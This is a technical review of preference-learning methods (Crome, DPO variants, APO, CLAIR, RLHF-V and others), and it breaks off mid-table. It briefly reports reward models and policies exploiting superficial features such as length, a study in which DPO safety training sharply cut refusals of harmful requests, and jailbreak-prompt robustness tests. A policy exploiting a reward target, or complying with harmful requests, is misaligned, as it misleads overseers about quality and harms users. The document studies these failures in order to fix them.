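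*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) also compares answers on one criterion at a time, but it converts the results into numbers before combining them. An answer's score on a criterion is the share of other answers in its group that it beats. In the example, X, Y and Z would each score 1, 0.5 and 0 on the three criteria in some order, so they would tie again. Adding these scores never creates a cycle, but the scores depend on which other answers are in the group.

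Motwani and colleagues introduce a new criterion every 100 training steps and give it half the total weight, so that the policy can't keep exploiting a fixed target. On a test of short fiction, the trained model beat its starting version 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on one score for the whole rubric. People preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. They changed several things at once, including the use of comparisons and the gradual introduction of criteria, so the gap between 73.9% and 57.5% doesn't measure the benefit of separate scores alone.

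## Reward models trained on pairs that differ in one component

A developer can also keep a single score for the whole answer and change the comparisons that the reward model learns from. In the first example, a reward model trained only on votes about A and B gave a correct method a weight of about −0.13. Suppose the developer adds Rater 1's votes on one minimal pair, B and B with the correct method. Trained on both sets of votes, the model gives a correct method a weight of 1.0 and gives warmth and the worked example a combined weight of 1.4. It then ranks the answer with all three merits first. Collecting such votes for thousands of prompts is expensive, so recent methods assign the labels without asking raters.

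### How Crome builds its pairs

Crome, the method that *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces, starts from a public dataset of about 60,000 preference pairs and adds new ones in five steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question with its two answers and names five qualities that matter for that question.
2. For each quality, it lists features of an answer that would raise or lower it.
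3. It rewrites the rejected answer to improve one quality at a time and the preferred answer to worsen one at a time, with instructions to preserve everything else. An improved version counts as better than its original, and a worsened version as worse.
4. A language model checks each rewrite. It fails those in which the target barely changed or something else did.
5. The researchers attach pairs of answers to unrelated questions and label them as ties.

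A reward model trained on the original data then predicts the label of every new pair. The researchers discard the pairs for which the predicted probability is within 0.2 of the label, leaving those on which the model is uncertain or wrong. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

One published example uses a request for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The model listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as qualities of an answer. It made the preferred answer less accurate by replacing the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they make the sky brighter.

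Other rewrites of the same answers isolated a single component less well. The rejected answer didn't explain how the gases warm the planet, and the accuracy and completeness rewrites added almost the same sentence about trapped heat. The rewrite meant to make the preferred answer wordier also introduced a contradiction. It says that cleared land reflects less sunlight, and then that the sunlight "is reflected back" once the trees are gone. The checking model passed all three and failed only one of the ten rewrites.

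Crome also compares rewrites with originals, which RATE's second rewrite was designed to avoid. But the labels prefer the rewrite in the improved pairs and the original in the worsened ones, so a reward model that always scored the rewriter's style higher would not fit them. The discarding step could upset this balance.

### Why some pairs are ties

Improving one quality often changes others. A more complete answer is usually longer, so a reward model could fit the completeness pairs by rewarding length. The ties are meant to prevent this. Suppose the developer takes two versions of the shirt answer, one with a worked example and one without, and attaches both to the question "What is the capital of Peru?" Neither version answers the question, so the pair is a tie. If the reward model still scores the longer one higher, length or some other superficial feature is probably responsible, and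 training on the tie reduces the gap.

The training loss combines both kinds of pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \ln \sigma(\Delta)\; -\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta) + \ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the first answer's score minus the second's, and the preferred answer comes first in each preference pair. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the experiments. The first sum decreases as $\Delta$ increases, and the second is smallest when $\Delta$ is zero.

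The ties don't strictly rule out a preference for length, because the tied pairs contain only irrelevant answers. A reward model could satisfy every tie and still reward length in relevant answers, which would be an interaction between length and relevance.

The ablations, which remove or replace part of a method, show where the ties help. Results are percentage-point differences from RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from other questions to the training data. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, and Chat-Hard is its set of difficult chat pairs. reWordBench repeats the test after changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases and stray punctuation.

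| Ties added to the rewritten pairs | RewardBench average | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Two answers under an unrelated question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| An answer and its paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| The better answer and a worse one rewritten to match it | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |

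The gains in safety and reasoning came from the rewritten pairs, and the ties added little. Ties with unrelated questions removed a large loss on Chat-Hard, but the other kinds of tie did not. On reWordBench, though, ties with unrelated questions did slightly worse than no ties, and the last kind of tie did best.

### What Crome improved

The row for unrelated questions contains the headline results of the first version of the paper: gains over RRM of 5.4 points on average, 13.2 in safety and 7.2 in reasoning. Those come from a single training run. Averaged over three runs, as in the 2026 version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, the gains are 5.3, 12.4 and 7.1:

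| Reward model | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

On safety, Crome's gain over the standard model is 9.7 points, which is smaller than its gain over RRM because RRM scored below the standard model. All three models in the table read both answers together and pick the better one. When the researchers trained models that score each answer separately, as the Bradley–Terry formula requires, Crome's average lead over RRM shrank to 2.0 points, and Crome fell 3.3 points behind RRM on Chat-Hard.

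More data doesn't explain the improvement, because giving RRM 50% more ordinary pairs left its average at 82.6. Crome also did better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that wrote its training pairs. Gemini scored 85.0 on RewardBench when the researchers asked it to judge the answers directly, but they didn't give it a list of qualities to consider, so it may be able to score higher.

The test of length bias used 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. Crome chose correctly in 83.2% of them, RRM in 67.7% and the standard model in 63.5%. Crome therefore relied much less on length, even if the ties don't guarantee this in theory. On reWordBench, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change, with a median gain of 5.6 points. It gained 28 to 51 points on three kinds of jailbreak prompt (text meant to trick a model into accepting harmful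 requests), but did 31 points worse than RRM when the test appended a second piece of code to each answer.

Reward models are also used in best-of-N selection, where a policy writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. GPT-4 compared Crome's picks with the standard model's on 2,985 prompts. With four answers per prompt, it preferred Crome's pick 28% of the time and the standard model's 14% of the time. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. The rest were ties. GPT-4 was told to judge mainly by content and to ignore style, formatting and length unless they affected clarity or usefulness. It therefore judged quality by much the same standard that Crome's training pairs were built to teach.

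When the reward models chose from 32 answers to each harmful prompt in a test set, the chosen answer complied 39.4% of the time with Crome and 42.1% with the standard model. With two answers to choose from, both rates were about 32%. Harmful compliance therefore rose with the number of candidates under both models, but more slowly under Crome. Crome also consistently chose more correct solutions to school mathematics problems than the other two reward models.

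### Separating length from content

Crome doesn't need a list of superficial features, whereas *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) targets one specific feature, length. It uses pairs of answers that say the same thing at different lengths, and pairs that have different content but about the same length. GPT-4o-mini wrote roughly 940,000 variants of answers from 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer answer was preferred.

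The first kind of pair is used to test for length bias. Suppose a reward model scores a long answer L higher than a short answer S. The researchers shorten L to the length of S while keeping its meaning, and the comparison flips if the model now scores S higher. They treat a pair as length-biased if more than half of such comparisons flip, which happened in 47% of cases. Noise in the reward model would also cause some flips, and paraphrasing L without changing its length would show how often.

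For each biased pair, Kim and colleagues then add training examples in which S beats the shortened L. They also add examples in which an answer beats a version of the same length with worse content. This gave about 412,000 comparisons, which they used to retrain an existing reward model with three billion parameters. They compared it with the original and with ODIN, an earlier design that separates length from quality inside the reward model. They then trained a policy with each:

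| | Original | ODIN | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: accuracy when people preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 46.3% | 49.3% |
| Reward model: RewardBench average | 48.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Policy: win rate | 28.5% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
| Policy: win rate adjusted for length | 19.0% | 12.2% | 37.2% |
| Policy: average answer length | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,118 |

The first row uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The original reward model was wrong three times out of four because it favoured long answers. Retraining removed that preference, but the retrained model's accuracy was still close to chance, at 49.3% on these votes and 50.6% on RewardBench. In ordinary chat, its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. These tests show that the model stopped relying on length, but they don't show that it learned to judge content.

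The policy results are better than expected from those figures. The new policy won more often than the old one, even before the adjustment for length, with answers about half as long. Brevity alone can't explain this, because ODIN's policy produced equally short answers and seldom won. The reward model may score this policy's answers more accurately than the benchmark's.

To label the first kind of pair, Kim and colleagues assume that the shortened answer keeps everything of value in the original, and that any preference between answers of equal length reflects their content. But a long explanation of how to reverse a discount may help a student because it repeats the idea in other words, and shortening it would lose that benefit even if the meaning stayed the same. The second assumption can also fail, because two answers of equal length can differ in tone.

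### Giving suspect pairs less weight

DynaCF uses altered answers without adding them to the training data. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, apply fixed rules to the preferred answer in each pair to neutralise its formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases. During training, they measure how much the reward model's judgement depends on these features:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(|m_i - m_{i,k}| + \mu F_{i,k}\big), \qquad w_i = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s_i)$$

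For pair $i$, $m_i$ is the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, and $m_{i,k}$ is the lead of its $k$-th altered version. $F_{i,k}$ is 1 if the altered version loses and 0 otherwise, $\mu$ is an extra penalty for such flips, and $w_i$ is the pair's weight in the usual loss. Suppose the preferred answer leads by 0.8. Without its headings it leads by 0.5, and without its stock phrases it trails by 0.1. If $\mu$ is 0.2, the sensitivity $s_i$ is (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.7, and the pair gets 0.3 of the normal weight.

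The sensitivity has to be recalculated as the model trains. When Liu and colleagues calculated it only once, before training, overall accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark fell from 69.0% to 66.4%. An untrained reward model has not yet picked up any shortcuts, so its sensitivity doesn't show which pairs will encourage them. With regular updates, overall accuracy rose to 73.1% instead. Accuracy on the benchmark's hard pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, again from below chance to chance level. These figures are for a model with four billion parameters. A model twice as large gained less, rising from 72.2% to 74.2% overall.

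DynaCF is more cautious than Crome, since a faulty variant changes only the weight of a genuine preference and can't introduce a false one. It still assumes that formatting and tone should make no difference. If someone chose an answer because its steps were clearly laid out, DynaCF would give that preference less weight. Pairs for which the rules produce no usable variant keep their full weight, however much they depend on superficial features.

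PRIMT (2025) makes similar edits outside text, changing single steps of robot trajectories, the recorded sequences of a robot's movements. A pair that differs in one step links the label to that step, which a comparison of two unrelated trajectories can't do. But changing one step can also change later ones. If a gripper closes a moment earlier, the object may be somewhere else in every later step.

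### Who decides what should matter

All of these text methods rely on a prior judgement about which changes should affect a preference. Crome labels each rewritten pair according to the instruction given to the rewriter. If the rewriter was told to make an answer more complete, the new version is labeled as the better one, whether or not anyone would prefer it.

Such a label can be wrong even when the rewrite is perfect, because Crome improves rejected answers, which often have other faults. For Rater 3, adding a worked example to an answer with a wrong method lowers its value by 0.4, yet the rewrite would count as more complete and be labeled as preferred. The discarding step makes this worse because it keeps exactly those pairs where a reward model trained on real preferences disagrees with the label, and that model might correctly predict that the example does harm. The procedure can't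 distinguish disagreements caused by shortcuts, which need correcting, from those that reflect real preferences.

The labels also don't show how much each quality matters. Votes on a minimal pair would show that Rater 1 cares more about a correct method than Rater 2 does, whereas an assigned label makes the correct version win every time. Gemini gives each quality an importance score, such as 0.3 for accuracy and 0.1 for conciseness in the global warming example, but the loss doesn't use these scores. Only the original preference pairs show how people trade one quality against another.

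Different models name somewhat different qualities. For 50 questions, the researchers compared the five qualities named by Gemini 2.0 Flash with those named by Gemma 3, and on average about 3.5 to 3.7 of the five matched. The choice matters, because accuracy on RewardBench dropped markedly when the researchers replaced the named qualities with emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice. But length and formatting are not always superficial. In the global warming example, Gemini counted format and conciseness among the qualities that matter, which is reasonable when someone has asked for a table. Unlike a fixed list of superficial features, naming qualities separately for each question allows for this.

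Benchmark scores can't fully validate the labels, because benchmarks also depend on judgements about which answer is better. In one RewardBench prompt, a user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. The benchmark labels as better an answer that declines and recommends a lawyer, but Crome and both other reward models gave a higher score to the answer that drafted the notice. Many users would probably prefer the draft. On held-out pairs from its own training dataset, Crome's accuracy was 74.0%, compared with 74.6% for the standard model and 75.2% for RRM. Crome's training may have made it rely less on shortcuts that happened to work on that dataset, or less on some of the preferences the dataset records.

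A direct test would show people the rewritten pairs, without saying which version is the improved one, and count how often their choices match the assigned labels. A hundred pairs for each quality, the number *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used for each suspect feature, would measure agreement to within about ten percentage points. If people chose the "improved" version only half the time for some quality, that quality should not supply training labels. The test would be most useful for pairs in which the improved answer is still wrong in some other way.

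Another option is to have raters explain their preferences. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) presents ReCouPLe, which trains a reward model on both preferences and the reasons for them. Compared with the baselines, its reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate when conditions differed from training, and the resulting policies performed up to twice as well on new tasks. The method depends on raters knowing what caused their preferences, but they often don't.

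## Language models trained on pairs that differ in one component

Crome trains a reward model on altered answers. DPO skips the reward model and can train a language model directly on pairs that include such answers. When the two answers in a pair differ in one component, that difference largely determines which words training makes more or less probable.

### Where a small edit puts the training signal

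For a single pair, DPO moves the policy's parameters in this direction:

$$\beta c\,\big[\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big], \qquad c = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G(y_l) - G(y_w)\,]\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla$ of a log-probability is the change in the parameters that raises it fastest. The factor $c$ shrinks as the policy comes to favour the winner. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it:

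$$\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

If both answers begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel. When the pair is answer B and the hybrid with A's method, "Good question!" drops out of the update, and the first words that affect it are "Divide" in the winner and "Add" in the loser. *TAB-PO* (2026), which deals with structured outputs, points out that DPO therefore has no direct way to raise the probability of a shared opening when the policy gives it too little.

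The words after the edit may be the same in both responses, but they follow different text, so their terms in the DPO loss don't cancel exactly. This matters if the researcher forgot to repair the hybrid and the winner reads "Divide by 0.8. That gives $48." DPO also raises the probability of the winner's later tokens, so it trains the policy to write "$48" after "Divide by 0.8".

Developers can avoid this by leaving the unedited words out of the loss. *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (2025) does this for models that describe images. It masks the text around a false claim and cuts off everything after it. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) aligns the two answers token by token and applies DPO only where they differ. If the rejected answer is ABCD and the preferred answer is AXCZ, the loss compares X and Z with B and D.

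### When the preferred answer loses probability too

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, and that gap can widen while both fall. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement", because the lost probability has to go to other answers.

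Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive when this happens. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small training step, with $C$ a positive constant:

$$\Delta \ln \pi_w \approx C\,(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l), \qquad \Delta \ln \pi_l \approx C\,(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2)$$

The winner becomes less probable when the overlap $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. In simplified settings, Yuan and colleagues show that this overlap grows as the two answers share more tokens, so minimal pairs are at particular risk of making the winner less probable.

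The formula also shows what happens to the text that cancels. Write $s$ for the gradient of the shared opening, and $a$ and $b$ for the gradients of the rest of the winner and the loser, so that $g_w = s + a$ and $g_l = s + b$. Then:

$$\Delta \ln \pi_w \approx C\,\big[\,s\cdot(a-b) + a\cdot(a-b)\,\big]$$

The update is proportional to $a - b$ and doesn't contain $s$. But the network uses the same parameters to predict every word, so a step aimed at the edit also changes the probability of the opening, by the first term. The loss doesn't penalize this change because it affects both answers equally. If a shared opening has 95 tokens and each becomes 1% less probable, the opening's log-probability falls by about 0.95. If the log-probability of the winner's edited words rises by 0.5, the loss improves even though the winner as a whole has lost over a third of its probability.

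Displacement can even move probability to an answer with the opposite meaning. Suppose a model places three words on a scale, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. It scores each word by multiplying its position by an internal state and adding a constant. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of the difference between them, which is −1 − (−2) = +1. After a step of one unit, each word's score has changed by its position on the scale:

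| Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 2 | 79% | 1 | 49% |
| Never (rejected) | 0 | 11% | −2 | 2% |
| Yes | 0 | 11% | 1 | 49% |

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most. Razin and colleagues observed this in real models trained on a single prompt to prefer one of two one-word replies. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

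The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two replies to each harmful request in a set, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, so a second model chose between them. After DPO, the share of requests the model refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO also tends to hurt performance in mathematics, where few answers are correct, so lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones.

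To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues score how similar a winner and a loser look to the model. They add up the model's internal states over all positions in each answer, giving $H_w$ and $H_l$, and compute the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with internal states in place of gradients. On subsets of UltraFeedback, pairs with higher CHES scores consistently caused larger falls in the winners' probability. Edit distance didn't predict the falls, although earlier work had attributed them to pairs with small edit distances. The result suggests checking how similar the model's internal states are for two versions, as well as how many words changed. It doesn't show that deliberate small edits are safe, because these were ordinary preference pairs.

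In the safety experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. This filter suits minimal pairs poorly because it is likely to discard many of the pairs that best isolate a change. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and presents MixDPO, a training method that keeps them and outperformed two existing remedies for displacement.

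### Objectives that control the preferred answer's probability

The simplest alternative to filtering is to add a term that trains the policy to imitate the winner. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, this also kept refusals from falling, though they rose less than with filtering. DPO-Positive, which Yuan and colleagues describe, adds a penalty only when the winner is less probable under the policy than under the reference model.

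Another option is to push less hard against the loser. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the loser's term $G(y_l)$ by a number $f$ slightly below 1. The gradient difference in the update becomes:

$$g_w - f g_l = (1-f)\,s + a - f b$$

With $f = 0.95$, the shared opening no longer cancels and gets 5% of a full upward push, but the policy separates winners from losers less well. Both effects grow as $f$ decreases.

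Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Let $t$ be the factor by which training has multiplied an answer's probability. The standard penalty is based on $t\ln t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. The DPO loss also corresponds to a version of the training problem that applies this penalty only to answers in the dataset. Under mild assumptions, the best policy for that version cuts the probability of every such answer, including winners, to at most 37% of its original value. Their method, SquaredPO, instead uses $\frac{1}{2}(\ln t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. In practice, this divides $\beta$ by $t$ for each answer, so if training has halved the winner's probability, its $\beta$ doubles. In summarisation tests, SquaredPO reduced displacement and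 performed about as well as DPO.

These methods treat a falling winner as a fault, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that it depends on how good the winner is. Suppose the winners in a dataset deserve 8 out of 10, the losers 6, and the policy's usual answers 9. Making the winners more probable would then make the policy worse. Their anchored preference optimization (APO) therefore has two versions. With $r(y) = \beta\,G(y)$, the losses for one pair are:

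$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r(y_w)) + \sigma(r(y_l)), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r(y_w)) - \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$$

APO-zero raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, which suits pairs whose winner is better than the policy's own answers. APO-down lowers both probabilities, the loser's by more, and suits pairs whose winner is worse than the policy's own answers.

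### Several revisions from one annotation

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, collected human feedback to build pairs of answers that differ in one passage. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, writing two long answers to each. Four annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list and then chose the better answer. The final data covered 277 answers with 1,303 disliked passages, an average of 4.7 per answer.

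The same Llama model then revised each answer one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. This gives a chain $a^0, a^1, a^2, \dots, a^*$, where $a^0$ is the original answer, $a^*$ is the fully revised one, and each version counts as better than the one before it. The reviser could change words around the passage to keep the text coherent, but the researchers regenerated any chain that failed an edit-distance check.

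Annotating a pair of answers this way took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than choosing between them (419 seconds), perhaps because careful reading takes up most of the time either way. Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47), but their agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. They didn't have to mark every fault, so two people could mark different passages and still accept each other's choices. But a policy trained on these revisions still learns from the faults that particular annotators happened to notice.

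The researchers trained the Llama model on different pairs from these data and had four people compare the resulting policies' answers. They also used an AI judge:

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of fully revised answers | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two ordinary answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
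| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, matched in number | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Among human judges, the policy trained on all stepwise edits leads the one trained on ordinary pairs by 169 Elo points, an expected win rate of 73%. Its lead over the policy trained on full rewrites is 22 points, an expected win rate of 53%, and is not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 155 points ahead to 52 behind. Because there were only 263 human comparisons for seven models, even its 109-point lead over the policy trained on first edits could be due to chance, although the AI judge found a clear difference between those two.

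The policies trained on edits differed from the one trained on ordinary pairs in more than their data. They all started from the model that had imitated the full rewrites, and APO-down was the best of four training objectives for them. The policy trained on ordinary pairs started from the original model and did best with DPO. The starting point probably explains little of any difference in results, since imitation alone brought no improvement, but the objective may explain more.

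Edited pairs could help because each one isolates a single change, because the winners are better than anything the policy would have written, or because one annotation yields more pairs. The study tests the last explanation directly. Its method gives about ten pairs for every pair of answers annotated, but training on all 1,303 stepwise edits instead of 277 raised the human-judged score by only 14 points. The number of pairs therefore explains little of the improvement here.

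Isolating a single change doesn't clearly explain the results either. Full rewrites change several passages at once, while each stepwise pair changes one. With 277 pairs of each kind, models trained on stepwise edits scored 8 points higher than those trained on full rewrites with human judges, but 15 points lower with the AI judge. First edits also isolate one change, yet models trained on them did worse than those trained on matched stepwise edits with both human and AI judges. First edits always correct the first fault marked in an answer, so the policy may learn little about faults that tend to come later.

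Full rewrites may have done better than first edits because they address every marked fault, which makes for better winners. If so, the policy may have learned more about which faults to avoid, rather than benefiting from copying the winners, since imitating them gained nothing and APO-down doesn't try to make them more probable.

Unlike full rewrites, stepwise pairs can also label a contradictory answer as an improvement. For example, the reviser might correct the method in the shirt answer one step before correcting the result. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate versions may be worse than the originals because they are inconsistent in style or goals. They also found that DPO could fail catastrophically on stepwise pairs. Likelihood displacement is one possible explanation, but they didn't establish the cause.

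### Better winners or closer pairs

CLAIR, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' earlier revision method, included a control for the quality of the winners. In 2024 they built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each. In the CLAIR dataset, GPT-4-turbo revised the policy's own answer. The control paired the policy's answer with one that GPT-4-turbo had written from scratch. In the other two, GPT-4-turbo chose between two answers by the policy, or the pairs came from other models, with choices already made. The table shows how similar the paired answers were and the best gains on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a test made up of difficult questions with known answers:

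| Winner and loser | Shared tokens | Edit distance (characters) | Gain, June version | Gain, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision and the policy's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| Two answers by the policy | 39% | 1,258 | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| Two answers by other models | 18% | 1,203 | 2.70 | 4.80 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer and the policy's answer | 24% | 1,607 | 2.45 | 5.05 |

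CLAIR's gain of 7.65 percentage points closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. However, each gain in the table is the highest across all training objectives and 18 checkpoints (saved stages of training). CLAIR's average gain over the checkpoints was 2.93 points on the June version. The results for the four datasets were also much closer together on the August version, and on AlpacaEval, pairs of the policy's own answers did better than CLAIR.

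Comparing the two datasets under the same objective is more informative. With APO-zero, training on CLAIR pairs raised the score by 7.65 points on the June version and 5.95 on the August version, while training on pairs whose winners were GPT-4-turbo's own answers lowered it by 1.70 and 4.85. A stronger model wrote the winners in both datasets, so better winners can't explain the difference. The result also depended heavily on the objective. With DPO, training on CLAIR pairs raised the June score by only 0.55 points.

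The result supports using pairs that are close together, but it doesn't show that isolating one component helps. GPT-4-turbo was instructed to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together. In one published example, it corrected a count of Paris restaurants from two to three and also added a remark about Paris being a culinary capital. CLAIR pairs were only 12% closer in edit distance than pairs of answers by the policy. A revision of the policy's answer also stays close to what the policy would write, which could help training however many qualities changed.

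Deshmukh and colleagues studied this last possibility with two models of seven and eight billion parameters, on problems that each model had failed in all 16 attempts. A larger model made the smallest edit that turned a failed attempt into a correct solution. The researchers then kept the solutions correct but moved them further from what the policy would write. The balance between learning the hard problems and keeping existing skills worsened as the solutions became more distant. Retention, measured by accuracy on other problems from the same benchmark, was 0.916 with minimal corrections and 0.744 with reference solutions written independently of the policy. Since all the winners were correct, closeness to the policy's own writing made a difference beyond correctness.

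Their mathematical analysis also favors minimal corrections. In the worst case, the policy's errors grow in proportion to the length of the solution when corrections are minimal, and with the square of the length when training replaces the whole answer. The corrections also have to be made to the policy's latest attempts. When the researchers reused a fixed set of corrections, the balance between learning and retention collapsed as the policy changed.

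### Giving the edited words more weight

If isolation helps because it directs training to the right words, a developer could strengthen the effect by giving those words more weight. RLHF-V, an early attempt at this, trained a model to describe images without inventing things. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had people correct the false parts of about 1,400 answers. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. In the DPO loss, the researchers then replaced each answer's log-probability with a weighted average:

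$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{unchanged}} \ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{corrected}} \ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

$\gamma$ is 5, so $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. $N$ keeps longer answers from counting for more. If ten of 64 tokens belong to corrected segments, their share of the total weight rises from 16% to 48%.

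On 146 test questions, human judges found a false statement in 74.7% of the starting model's answers and 55.5% of the trained model's. Weighting contributed little to this improvement, since ordinary DPO on the same corrections gave 57.5%, a difference of about three answers. The recipe also included further training on a human-labelled dataset of questions about images, which alone reduced the share to 65.1%, half of the total improvement.

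Yu and colleagues also trained a model on 2,200 overall preferences about the same kind of error. It did about as well as their model trained on 200 corrections. The two datasets had different annotators and used answers from different models, so it's unclear how much of the result came from isolating the errors and how much from data quality. The corrections also supplied true statements, which might be missing from both answers in an ordinary pair.

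Later methods mostly replaced the human correctors with AI models. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) describes several. HA-DPO uses GPT-4 and detailed image annotations to correct false claims, and OPA-DPO uses a version of GPT-4 that can see images to compare the text with the picture. TPO replaces claims topic by topic, with a procedure meant to keep the style the same.

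A policy can avoid false claims by making fewer claims of any kind. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods of training the same model, using a score out of 100 that combines the share of false claims with the share of visible objects that the descriptions mention. On AMBER, a benchmark for false claims about images, the untrained model scored 76.5, ordinary DPO 77.7 and OPA-DPO only 67.8. The paper's new method, SCAPO, scored 82.8. It scores each part of a sentence separately rather than using pairs, and it penalises false claims and rewards newly mentioned objects. So correcting errors isn't enough if the training data never reward the policy for including more.

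Putting more weight on the edited words helped far more in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). They taught Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese or without commas. Whenever the model broke an instruction, an editor replaced a short span, on average less than two tokens long, and the model continued from there until its reasoning complied. The researchers then trained the model to imitate either the complete edited texts or only the edited spans:

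| | Starting model | Imitating the whole text | Imitating the edited spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions like those in training | 13% | 40.3% | 87% |
| Followed unfamiliar kinds of instruction | 2% | 5% | 68.4% |
| Correct answers to olympiad mathematics problems | 61% | 61% | 57% |

The version trained on edited spans and the version trained to imitate the whole text used the same texts, so the quality and number of examples can't explain the difference in results. The version trained on edited spans also had a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on the rest of the text. Without that penalty, its results varied more between runs but were still better than those from imitating the whole text.

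The contrast with RLHF-V probably arises because DPO and imitation treat unedited words differently. In DPO, the loser contains most of the same words as the winner, so much of their effect cancels before any weighting. Imitation has no loser to cancel them. If a text has 1,000 tokens and the editor changed ten, 99% of the loss concerns words that the model wrote itself. Yakovleva and colleagues didn't test DPO on their edits, so their result shows that directing the loss to the right words helps, but not whether minimal pairs are better than ordinary ones.

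### A comparison that would separate the explanations

None of these experiments varies the number of changes in a pair while keeping the winner the same. CH-Wang and colleagues' chains already contain the material to do it. A researcher could take one pair from each chain in three ways:

| Winner | Loser | Changes in the pair |
|---|---|---|
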